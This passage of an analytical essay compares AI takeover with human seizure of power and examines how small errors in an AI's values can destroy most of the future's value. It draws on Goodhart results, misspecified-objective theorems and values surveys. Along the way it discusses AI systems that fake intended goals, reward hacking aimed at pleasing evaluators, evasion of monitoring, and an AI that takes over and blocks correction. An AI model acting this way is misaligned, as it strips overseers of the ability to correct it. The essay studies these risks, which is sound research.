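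Preference utilitarianism seems to offer Barnett a way around the problem, since on his reading a being's consciousness matters little so long as it gets what it wants. But it is unclear whether an unconscious system can want anything in the sense that matters. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen recorded in December 2025, mention the suggestion that rational agency requires justified beliefs and that conscious experience may be what justifies them, though they add that this isn't clear either.

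Even if unconscious preferences matter morally, a preference utilitarian still has to decide how many there are. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post observed that most people who expect disaster from misaligned AI imagine a single unconscious process pursuing one goal, not a civilisation. If that process gets its paperclips, a preference utilitarian might count one satisfied preference, against the billions that a human civilisation would satisfy. To reach a large total, Barnett needs either many AI agents with preferences of their own, or a theory on which one vast agent's preference counts for as much as a civilisation's.

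Consciousness could also make the AI's future much worse. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that pain evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, so a superintelligence might build worker programs that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. An AI with no concern for suffering could run enormous numbers of them. A utilitarian who became convinced that AI systems can feel would then have to consider futures worse than an empty universe. Such futures would not be possible if neither the AI systems nor anything they created felt anything.

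## The view that a human who seized power could be worse than an AI that did

Barnett and Greenblatt compared whole civilisations. But a takeover could leave one person in charge, and *H* would then be the expected score for someone who sought and gained absolute power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares that person with an AI that took over, and leans towards the view that the AI would be less bad. He calls the piece a rough research note. Forethought published it in January 2025 and updated it in May.

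Davidson claims that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI systems of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. He attributes the difference to what each was rewarded for. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards its subtler forms, because nobody can read people's thoughts or watch them all day. An AI system first learns from text full of selfishness and malice, but developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards it only for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor an AI's behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than society can monitor a person's.

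The weakness in this argument is its reliance on the word "appearing". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that an AI clever enough to take over could be like Grace's "monster", which only pretends to have the intended goal. Davidson accepts that people may reward superhuman systems for tricking them, but he hopes that developers can work up to monitoring such systems in stages, starting with ones they can already check.

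### Who seizes power

Even if the average AI is kinder than the average person, an AI ruler might be worse than a human one, because average people don't seize power. We have to compare a human who took over with an AI that took over.

Suppose we could score decency in points, and that only those who score below 40 would seize power. Humans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. Future AI systems average 60, but we are much less sure what they will be like, so their standard deviation is 30. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the results are:

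| | Average decency | Standard deviation | Proportion below 40 | Average decency of those below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 16% | 35 |
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 25% | 22 |

In an invented example, the average AI is 10 points better than the average human, but the average AI usurper is 13 points worse than the average human usurper. Davidson draws a graph with the same pattern. He thinks we know roughly how human values vary, since most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, whereas an AI might care about something that seems completely bizarre to us. The large spread in AI values therefore reflects our ignorance as well as real differences between systems.

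The result can easily go the other way. Davidson points out that people also differ enormously in how moral they are, and that a usurper would probably have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). If the human standard deviation were 20 and only people scoring below 20 seized power, human usurpers would average 11, worse than the 22 for AI systems.

How bad the human would be also depends on how they get power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage a coup. Such people have already competed hard for their positions, but they needn't be as ruthless as someone who stole a powerful AI. One LessWrong commenter argues that if AI companies protect their systems poorly, the people who end up in control will be those able and willing to break into large corporations or governments.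 Good security would improve the pool of people who might seize power much more than the pool of AI systems that might.

### What a takeover reveals

Davidson then corrects his graph. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its ultimate goals. Without that respect, even an agent with excellent goals would have a reason to take over, since power would let it do more good. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, or willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. There may be obstacles to making an AI accept correction that don't apply to giving it good goals.

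In the example, let the scores now measure how good an agent's goals are, and let a separate score for scruples determine who seizes power. Suppose the same 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems do so, and let *r* be the correlation between good goals and scruples in each group. The usurpers' goals then have average scores of

- humans: 50 − 15.3*r*
- AI systems: 60 − 38*r*.

If *r* is 1, the averages are those in the table. If *r* is 0, seizing power is no evidence about goals, and the AI keeps its 10-point lead. The AI is better if *r* is below about 0.44. Nobody knows what *r* is, and it could well differ between the groups. In humans, a lack of scruples often goes with a lack of concern for others, whereas in AI systems it might come from a separate failure of training.

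The commenter evhub thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty affects how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it is, evhub replied that it affects both. This is a serious problem for Davidson's correction. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Suppose also that the AI's future would score 0.5 in the easy cases and 0.02 in the hard ones. Before you know whether an AI will take over, the expected score is 0.26. Learning that one has taken over raises the chance that alignment was hard to 10 in 11 and lowers the expected score to about 0.06. This happens even though a takeover gives no further evidence about the AI's goals once you know whether alignment was easy or hard.

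Another commenter argues that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment narrowly fails with worlds where it narrowly succeeds. An AI that developers narrowly failed to align is more likely to keep some human values than the typical AI that takes over. This supports Davidson's case where the error is small, but most takeovers might not involve small errors.

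### Recognisable goals and worthwhile ones

Davidson also doubts that AI systems would have very alien values. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, and that developers will largely succeed in getting AI systems to pursue the good ones.

One critic replies that neural networks trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. A standard example is a network that was meant to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers. Another commenter answers that an AI may therefore not want what we tell it to want, but its goals could still fit human concepts. The critic accepts this but expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder for humans to understand, while admitting to having no strong evidence for this.

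The tumour example is still a problem for Davidson's argument. Everyone understands what a ruler is, but a galaxy full of rulers would be worth no more than a galaxy full of paperclips. A recognisable goal is therefore not enough, and his argument also depends on developers successfully choosing which recognisable goals an AI acquires.

He gives a good reason to worry about this himself. Much of future systems' training may consist of games, programming and AI research tasks that a computer scores. This could give them a drive to make progress every minute, to write well-organised code, or to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. They might even develop an aversion to clocks that show they are running late. If an AI with these drives took over, it might use the future for something almost worthless from a human perspective.

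Davidson still expects such systems to receive some training in kindness and honesty, and so to create a lot of value even if they waste large parts of the future. Whether they would create that much value depends on how they combined their goals. If an AI gave a tenth of the galaxies to happy people and the rest to tidy code, you might get about a tenth of what you wanted. If it looked for one design that served all its goals at once, that design might contain hardly any happiness.

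The mixture would also vary by industry. A system that counsels people would probably get much more training in kindness than one that manages logistics. Davidson suggests training programming systems in a virtual company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and people would sometimes rate their behavior. He thinks this would make a takeover less likely and improve the future if one happened.

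### Rulers worse than an empty universe

Human rulers may be more likely than AI systems to want others to suffer. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are more likely in a human, because an AI with alien values would have no interest in either and developers will try not to encourage them in AI. One commenter lists many other human motives for causing suffering, such as religious dogma, envy and ideas of justice, and argues that making humans suffer wouldn't help an AI achieve most goals it might have.

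A small chance of a cruel ruler can outweigh a large chance of a mediocre one. Suppose that 95% of human usurpers would create a future that you score at 0.2, and the other 5% would create one you score at −4. (This score means that you would need a four-in-five chance of the best future to make up for a one-in-five chance of the cruel one.) The average is then

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−4) = −0.01,

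so you would be slightly better off with an AI that left the universe empty.

But power could make some usurpers less harmful. Davidson notes that people with dark triad traits often behave badly because it gets them something. Rulers have less reason to mistreat people if they already have everything and their technology can make everyone else rich at almost no cost. This should make greedy or frightened rulers less harmful, but not those who enjoy cruelty.

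An AI is not certain to stay above 0 either. It might create workers that are useful to it but suffer, and it might also have learned some of our worse motives. One commenter expects the more alien AI values to end in extinction, but says partial alignment can make things worse. An AI that had learned from human writing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but had not learned mercy, might be more dangerous than one that cared only about paperclips. So an AI with values close to ours is more likely to create something you would love, but may also be more likely to create something you would hate.

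### What a human would leave standing

Several people in the discussion think a human ruler would at least keep humanity alive. According to one of them, almost no competent human wants extinction. Once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, so even a ruler who wants everyone to cower in fear needs them alive.

Another commenter replies that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed followers, and even Hitler had to protect his inner circle. The commenter finds it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred. An uncaring dictator might well prefer AI companions that are funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any person.

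One commenter gives a different defence of human rulers, saying that people who want power can have terrible goals for the world around them but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. The places a dictator sees every day might be bad, while most of the universe, too far away for him to supervise, might be pretty good. If so, *H* could be high even under a dreadful person, since nearly all galaxies are far away.

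This hopeful picture requires the dictator to let other people settle those galaxies. A sceptic replies that someone who simply wanted to keep power would send self-replicating probes to store all reachable matter as energy, to survive for as long as physics allows. The sceptic adds that many people have ugly political opinions about how *everyone* should live. A dictator who was indifferent to the distant galaxies might also leave them empty, and then they would add nothing to *H*.

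### Mistakes, advice and second thoughts

Davidson thinks incompetence matters a great deal. A ruler of the galaxies might face threats from other powerful agents, have to decide which commitments to make in advance, or discover a technology that could destroy civilisation. He expects any AI capable of seizing power to be smart enough to avoid enormous blunders, while a human might make them. However, he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. A human who took over with AI's help would have such advice, so the main risk is that they would ignore it or ask for advice that flattered them.

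One commenter thinks nearly all human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because humans die, outside influences can change their minds, and they can value the whole range of things people care about. But someone else points out that a usurper would ask a superintelligent AI how to keep their power, and the AI might make them immortal and very hard to assassinate.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gives further reasons why we can't rely on tyrannies to collapse as they have in the past. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she says that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it and the Soviet Union lost out to rivals that ran things differently. A single ruler of the world would have no such rivals. Even if several powers survived, AI systems might be able to enforce a permanent deal dividing the universe among those powers.

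The ruler might still give up power voluntarily. Take the earlier scores of 0.5 for a future that humanity decides jointly, 0.05 for a usurper's future and 0.1 for the AI's, and suppose that the 0.05 applies only to usurpers who never hand power back. If the chance that a usurper does so is *k*, the human takeover is worth

0.05 + 0.45*k*,

which is more than 0.1 once *k* exceeds one in nine. People who have fought for absolute power may be less willing than that to give it up, but they could have centuries in which to reconsider.

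An AI could also reconsider its values, and might do so better than a human. But reflection needn't lead to your values, so much depends on whether the one reflecting starts with sympathy and doubt about their own judgment. People who seize power probably have less of both than most people, though few have none. An AI might have plenty if its training in kindness worked, or it might spend even a very long period of reflection only on how to better achieve a goal such as making paperclips.

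An AI seems less likely than a human to hand power back, because one that readily accepted human correction would probably not have taken over. The most likely exception is an AI that seized power to prevent a disaster and meant to return it. One commenter asked Claude Sonnet 3.6, an Anthropic model, about serving a fixed term as a "guardian" government. It answered that it would be extremely hesitant to take power and would work to make itself unnecessary. This is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do once nobody could remove it.

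The same commenter says people could appoint an AI that doesn't learn or change in office, so power couldn't corrupt it. That isn't possible with a human ruler. After a takeover, though, the AI itself would decide whether to change, and if it never changed, it would never correct the small error it began with.

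## How fast value falls as values differ

A small error in an AI's values could cost you almost nothing or almost everything. It costs little if the error is small for every possible outcome, as Jenner and Treutlein's 2*ε* guarantee shows. A slightly different proof of that guarantee also shows which errors do the damage. As before, *U* and *U*′ are your utility function and the AI's, *b* is the best available outcome by *U*, and *c* is the one the AI chooses. Your loss is

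*U*(*b*) − *U*(*c*)

= [*U*(*b*) − *U*′(*b*)] + [*U*′(*b*) − *U*′(*c*)] + [*U*′(*c*) − *U*(*c*)]

≤ [*U*(*b*) − *U*′(*b*)] + [*U*′(*c*) − *U*(*c*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because the AI rates *c* at least as highly as *b*. You therefore lose at most the amount by which the AI underrates your best outcome plus the amount by which it overrates its own choice. If neither amount exceeds *ε*, you lose at most 2*ε*.

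So if an AI costs you 0.98 on the own-values scale, at least one of those two errors must be 0.49 or more. Value can be fragile only if the AI makes a large error somewhere. But errors at two outcomes are enough, and the AI might be exactly right about trillions of others. (The comparison also needs a common scale. Doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change what the agent chooses, so you should first rescale the AI's function to match yours as closely as possible.)

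### Dividing a budget between two goods

Suppose you have one unit of resources to divide between friendship and knowledge. If you spend *x* on friendship and *y* on knowledge, you value the result at √(*xy*), so neither is worth anything without the other. You get the most value, 0.5, by spending half on each.

Now suppose an AI combines the two goods in the same way but gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so that it maximises *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4. It spends 0.6 on friendship and 0.4 on knowledge. The value to you is √0.24, or about 0.49, which is 98% of the best. An AI that gives friendship a weight of *w* keeps a fraction 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)) of the value:

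| Weight on friendship | Value kept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 20% |
| 1 | 0% |

Near the right weights, the loss grows with the square of the error. An error of 0.1 reduces value by 2%, and an error of 0.01 reduces it by 0.02%. At your preferred division, moving a little money from one good to the other makes almost no difference, since otherwise you would prefer a different division. The same is true whenever value changes smoothly and the best choice isn't at an extreme. This is good news for Grace, who asked about this kind of error, in which an AI values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

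The bottom row is an AI that ignores knowledge altogether, like Yudkowsky's agent without boredom. It spends everything on friendship and you get nothing.

An AI can reach the same result while caring about both goods. Suppose it *adds* them, maximising 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*, where *x* is friendship and *y* is knowledge. Every unit it moves from knowledge to friendship gains it 0.2, so it moves all of them. It would do the same with weights of 0.501 and 0.499. Those weights are almost exactly yours, but the AI's utility function is still badly wrong, because it rates friendship without knowledge, which you consider a total loss, about as highly as an equal mixture. If you added the goods too, you would lose very little under the same AI.

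Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about AI systems of this kind. It concerns "tradeoff proxies", utility functions that rise with everything you care about but may trade those things off at different rates from yours. They assume that your own utility also rises with each of these things and that the world can provide only a limited amount of them. Then for any possible world in which nobody could have more of one good thing without less of another, some tradeoff proxy will steer an AI towards that world, even if you like it least of all such worlds.

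One example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. It may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. An AI that cares about all the right things won't waste resources, but how much value is lost depends on how bad the worst efficient use of those resources is.

### Leaving something out

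*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the best-known theorem about leaving values out of an AI's goal. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a machine a fixed goal that mentions only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the goal will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that the goal mentions.

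This need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes might matter little. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any chosen level, whichever attributes the goal mentions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if further increases in each attribute matter less and less, relative to the resources they require, as you get more of it.

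How much value is lost depends heavily on how far the attributes left out of the AI's goal can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the system's goal mentions only revenue and quality, it pushes each of these to about 7.1. If diversity and well-being can't fall below 0, both end at 0, but the total is still 14.1, or 71% of the best possible.

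Leaving a good out of an AI's values can make the future worthless if goods multiply, as friendship and knowledge did in the earlier example, or if the omitted good can fall far below zero. Freedom from suffering can fall that far, so an AI that left it out might do enormous harm even by the values of someone who adds goods together.

The theorem also assumes nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining for a while if they regularly replace the goal with one that includes whatever they currently care about most, so long as the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly. An AI that had taken over would presumably not let anyone replace its goal.

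### Choosing one best design

Smooth trade-offs matter less if the value of the future depends on getting a single design right. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value is proportional to resources, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future consists of as many copies of that arrangement as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

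Suppose an AI's ideal differs slightly from yours and is worth only 1% as much by your values, as in Greenblatt's guess. If the AI copies its ideal across every galaxy, you get 1% of the value you could have had. More resources don't raise that share, because each extra galaxy contains the same mistake.

A slightly different ideal could be a hundred times worse if small losses of value multiply. Suppose an experience has 100 features, the AI gets each of them slightly wrong, and each mistake alone would reduce the experience's value by 4.5%. Multiplying the losses leaves 0.955^100 of the value, or about 1%. If the value of the experience is instead the average quality of its features, 95.5% remains.

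Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of different uses of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than nearly all the rest. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes could be worth ten years of life. They suspect both men exaggerated. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

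This is decent evidence that experiences differ greatly in value, but weaker evidence that two agents who both looked hard for the best experience would pick ones that differ in value by a factor of a hundred. An AI that had roughly learned what people enjoy wouldn't choose at random, and the loss depends on how often its favourite experiences are also among yours.

### One bad mistake

Cross and colleagues show that an AI can misjudge just one option and still cause a fatal outcome. They imagine an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees exactly with its makers about three of the four possible settings, but it rates the fourth highest and therefore chooses it, which makes two trains collide.

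Suppose all ratings lie between 0 and 1 and you don't rate any outcome as perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that one wrongly rated outcome is then enough for an AI to choose the outcome you consider worst, whether there are four outcomes or a trillion. If you rate some outcomes as perfect, the AI must also misrate every one of those to choose the worst, so people who consider many different futures perfect are better protected.

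The result is much the same if outcomes vary continuously. Someone could test an AI's values at randomly chosen points and require them to be as close to yours as they liked at nearly all points. Some utility function would still pass the test and peak at your worst outcome. You can construct one by adding a very thin spike to your own utility function at that outcome.

These results show that such utility functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the function with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a demanding test to be well aligned. We would need to know which utility functions training tends to produce to estimate the danger, and their model doesn't include this.

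### Searching through more options

Another approach is to model how errors are distributed among the options an AI considers. Suppose the options' true values follow a bell curve, and the AI scores each option at its true value plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores and the true values. An option whose score is *z* standard deviations above average will, on average, have a true value *ρz* standard deviations above average. The AI picks the option with the highest score, so its expected improvement over the average option is a fraction *ρ* of the best improvement available.

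For example, the best of a million options will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average. If *ρ* is 0.9, the AI's choice will be about 4.4 better. Searching a billion options raises these figures to about 6.1 and 5.5, so a longer search still makes things better for you. But the AI will be overconfident, since only *ρ*², or 81%, of the improvement in its score is real, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) also calculates. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls this kind of shortfall "regressional Goodharting", a term it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant.

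Extremal Goodhart requires a different distribution of errors. Suppose the AI scores 99.9% of options exactly right. For the rest it adds an error of at least 1, and errors larger than *x* occur with a frequency of 0.001/*x*³. The correlation between the scores and the true values is still more than 0.99, so the AI seems better than the last one. The results below are approximate, in standard deviations of true value:

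| Options searched | Best true value | Typical largest error | True value of the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 100 | 0.04 |

As the AI searches more options, the best true value among them rises slowly but the largest error rises quickly. With a billion options, the AI picks the one whose value it overestimates most. A large error doesn't make an option more likely to be good, so the choice is hardly better than a random one.

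How bad that is depends on the options. If they are plans that sensible people have suggested, an average one might be quite good. But Carlsmith is considering a search through all possible arrangements of matter, where an average arrangement is worth nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both patterns more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are "heavy-tailed" if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of an option falls back to the average as its score becomes very high. If the errors are independent but light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the score rises. The own-values scale stops at 1, so these theorems describe it only roughly,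 but an AI that rates a worthless future at 1 makes much the same mistake as in the heavy-tailed case.

Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a model for straying from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output that wrongly receives an enormous score. This could raise its average score without limit while making it no more useful.

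They also tested two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers as people would. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about these two models, but the researchers couldn't search all possible texts, and they warn that future reward models may differ.

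Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on how good the option is. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the AI is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes large random errors about middling ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. Because these errors vary more than true values do, a long search will find a middling option that scores higher than any excellent one. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why optimising small reward models too hard made the results worse in earlier experiments.

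In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this dependence. They find that if value and error both follow bell curves, and value varies more than error, optimisation keeps improving the result even if the two are correlated. But in their other case, where worse options are more likely to have huge errors, optimisation pushes the true value of the chosen option towards the lowest possible value, and the AI does worse than if it had chosen at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "strong" when optimisation does harm and "weak" when it is useless.

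*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results according to which optimisation remains useful if true value has a heavier tail than the errors. This complicates the argument from fat-tailed value. If a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, a poor choice loses more value, but the best uses are also easier to notice, because only a huge error could hide them. That helps only if the AI's errors don't grow with the value of what it is judging. An AI that misjudges everything by some random *factor* would make its largest errors about the most valuable things.

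We have little evidence about which pattern of errors a powerful AI would have. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in their training goals, reports that failures in current large models rarely look like total collapse. Instead, the models learn to look good when people evaluate them. But current systems may be near the top of the table above, where a flawed score is still a good guide.

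### Searching less, and telling the AI more

In the last example, an AI that stopped after a thousand options would do far better for you than one that considered a billion. An AI could also search widely but choose at random from the top 0.1% of scores. In the example this gives a true value a little above 3, however many options there are, because most of the options in that group really are good. Cross and colleagues recommend systems of this kind, called quantilizers. But quantilizers will hardly ever choose the very best option, so they will disappoint someone who cares only about futures close to the best.

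Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even if developers can tell an AI very little about what they want, some goal pursued with some limited amount of optimisation will leave them better off. Marklund et al. also argue that a highly capable AI with the same information would probably cause a catastrophe. For example, a robot that behaves randomly falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

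They also estimate how much developers would have to tell a highly capable AI to make it safe. The number of bits of information is at least

*D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the best chance the AI has, averaged over the situations it might face, of bringing about any one specific outcome if it tried. *D* is larger when good outcomes are rarer. Developers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to give the AI enough information about a great many of them. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI might need information about millions or billions of outcomes.

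The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of any other. Real values aren't like this. Someone who would like a galaxy of happy people would almost certainly like it just as much with one star moved. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which similar outcomes form groups and everything in a group has the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. An AI trained on human writing could learn general ideas that apply to many groups, so it might need much less information than the theorem implies. This leaves open how well those ideas would apply to futures unlike anything in its training.

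### Narrow targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about fragility from moral philosophy, without assuming that an AI is in charge. They ask how many of the futures we might get would achieve most of the possible value. They call a future "best feasible" if it is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and "mostly-great" if it is at least half as good as that. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, less than 1%) unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, and more or less "easygoing" otherwise.

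They begin by observing that many past societies had a terrible flaw, such as slavery, that most people at the time didn't recognise. A future society might be rich and contented but still, for example, treat digital minds badly.

To show how one flaw could spoil everything else, they treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores only 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that, or 0.24.

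The assumption that the factors are independent matters a lot. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about suffering and freedom. If all five factors were always equal to each other, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as one at the 99.9th percentile. The real figure might be somewhere between that and the figure for independent factors, if multiplication is the right model at all.

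Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views could be easygoing. If value is proportional to resources, a great future has to use most of the 20 billion galaxies that we could ever affect, and use them for something close to the best possible purpose. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best possible future.

Even if value has an upper limit, it could still be roughly proportional to the resources we use well. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain countless alien civilisations, human actions make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line.

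The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that a wonderful society in one solar system gets halfway to the limit. If good and bad things have separate limits, then one solar system's worth of bad things, in a civilisation that has spread to every reachable star, might cancel half the value of all the good things. On a view like this, a future needs relatively few good things to achieve much of the possible value, but it can lose much of that value unless it has almost no bad things.

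A view that subtracts the bad from the good *before* applying the limit is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things is worth nothing, but adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

I find this argument more convincing about impartial morality than about what people would want on reflection. Many people may care mostly about their own lives and the people they love, and they needn't give that up just because it would be a strange way to judge the value of galaxies. Their values might be satiable, meaning that a modest share of the future could fully satisfy them.

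A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. *No Easy Eutopia* is about futures in which nobody makes a special effort. If the target is narrow by your values, both *A* and *H* are low unless whoever is in charge aims at something very close to it.

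### The same mathematics for people

None of these results depends on the optimiser being a machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write about a human and a robot, but their proof would also hold if the agent were a person. Economists had long studied the same problem among humans. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's flawed goal to an employment contract that can't cover every situation. Employers and workers often expect to renegotiate when something unexpected happens, but that wouldn't be possible with a worker who had total power.

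So if a human ruler divides resources between friendship and knowledge 60 to 40, you lose 2%, just as you would with an AI. If the ruler thinks only friendship matters, you lose everything. A human who fills the universe with an experience worth 1% of your favourite does as much damage as an AI that does the same. A human ruler with a superintelligent adviser could also search through as many options as an AI could.

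Any advantage of a future shaped by other people must therefore come from how much their values differ from yours, and in what way. If other people mostly give somewhat different weights to the same things, and combine them in the same way, you would lose little. But some people disagree about how goods combine. One person thinks a life of pleasure without knowledge is empty, and another thinks it is good but could be slightly better. If the second person ruled the galaxies and chose only pleasure, the first would consider that future worthless.

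## How far humans differ from one another, and AI systems from humans

Whether other people's values are a smaller danger to you than an AI's depends on how far people's values differ from one another and how far the AI's differ from people's. To measure the first difference properly, you would pick two people at random, let both reflect for as long as they liked, give one of them control of the galaxies, and have the other score the result. The average score over many pairs would be *H* for a typical human in charge. To measure the second, you would replace the person in charge with the AI, and the average score would be *A*.

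Nobody can run that experiment. Existing studies record what people and language models say now, without long reflection, about situations in which they have little power. They also count differences between answers without measuring how bad the consequences of those differences would be.

### What people say they value

The World Values Survey asks people about religion, politics, family and work. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the answers of about 95,000 of these respondents to score each person on ten values, such as power, tradition, security and benevolence, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

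They then sorted the respondents into five types. People in the largest type, 37% of the total, score high on independence and on wanting new experiences. Another 24% have subdued scores on all ten values. People in the rarest type, about 10%, want excitement, power and independence. Countries differ mainly in the share of people in each type.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a dispute over how much people's values depend on their country. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units that people organise themselves around. If, for example, a tenth of the variance in values lies between countries, the average squared distance between two compatriots is 90% of that between two people chosen from anywhere, so the distance itself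 is only about 5% smaller. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, you wouldn't gain much from the random ruler being from your own country.

Some of the measured differences may not be differences in values. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning that the World Values Survey's value scales don't support meaningful comparisons outside rich post-industrial democracies, because people elsewhere may understand the questions differently.

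The Moral Machine experiment tested trade-offs more directly by having visitors to a website decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that they made 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories, and that the answers varied by country on questions such as whether to favour the young over the old. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), people worldwide generally preferred to spare more lives and to save humans before animals, and the countries formed three large clusters.

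These differences look mostly like different weights on the same considerations, and such differences do little harm when value changes smoothly. But the participants were volunteers, and a crash is a familiar sort of emergency. They weren't asked about stranger outcomes, such as whether a galaxy of blissful machines would be valuable.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Even after years of thinking about such questions, academic philosophers disagree. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 of them. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), 32% deontology (which emphasises duties), and 37% virtue ethics (which emphasises character). They agreed more about Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any experiences they chose; 77% would stay out and 13% would plug in.

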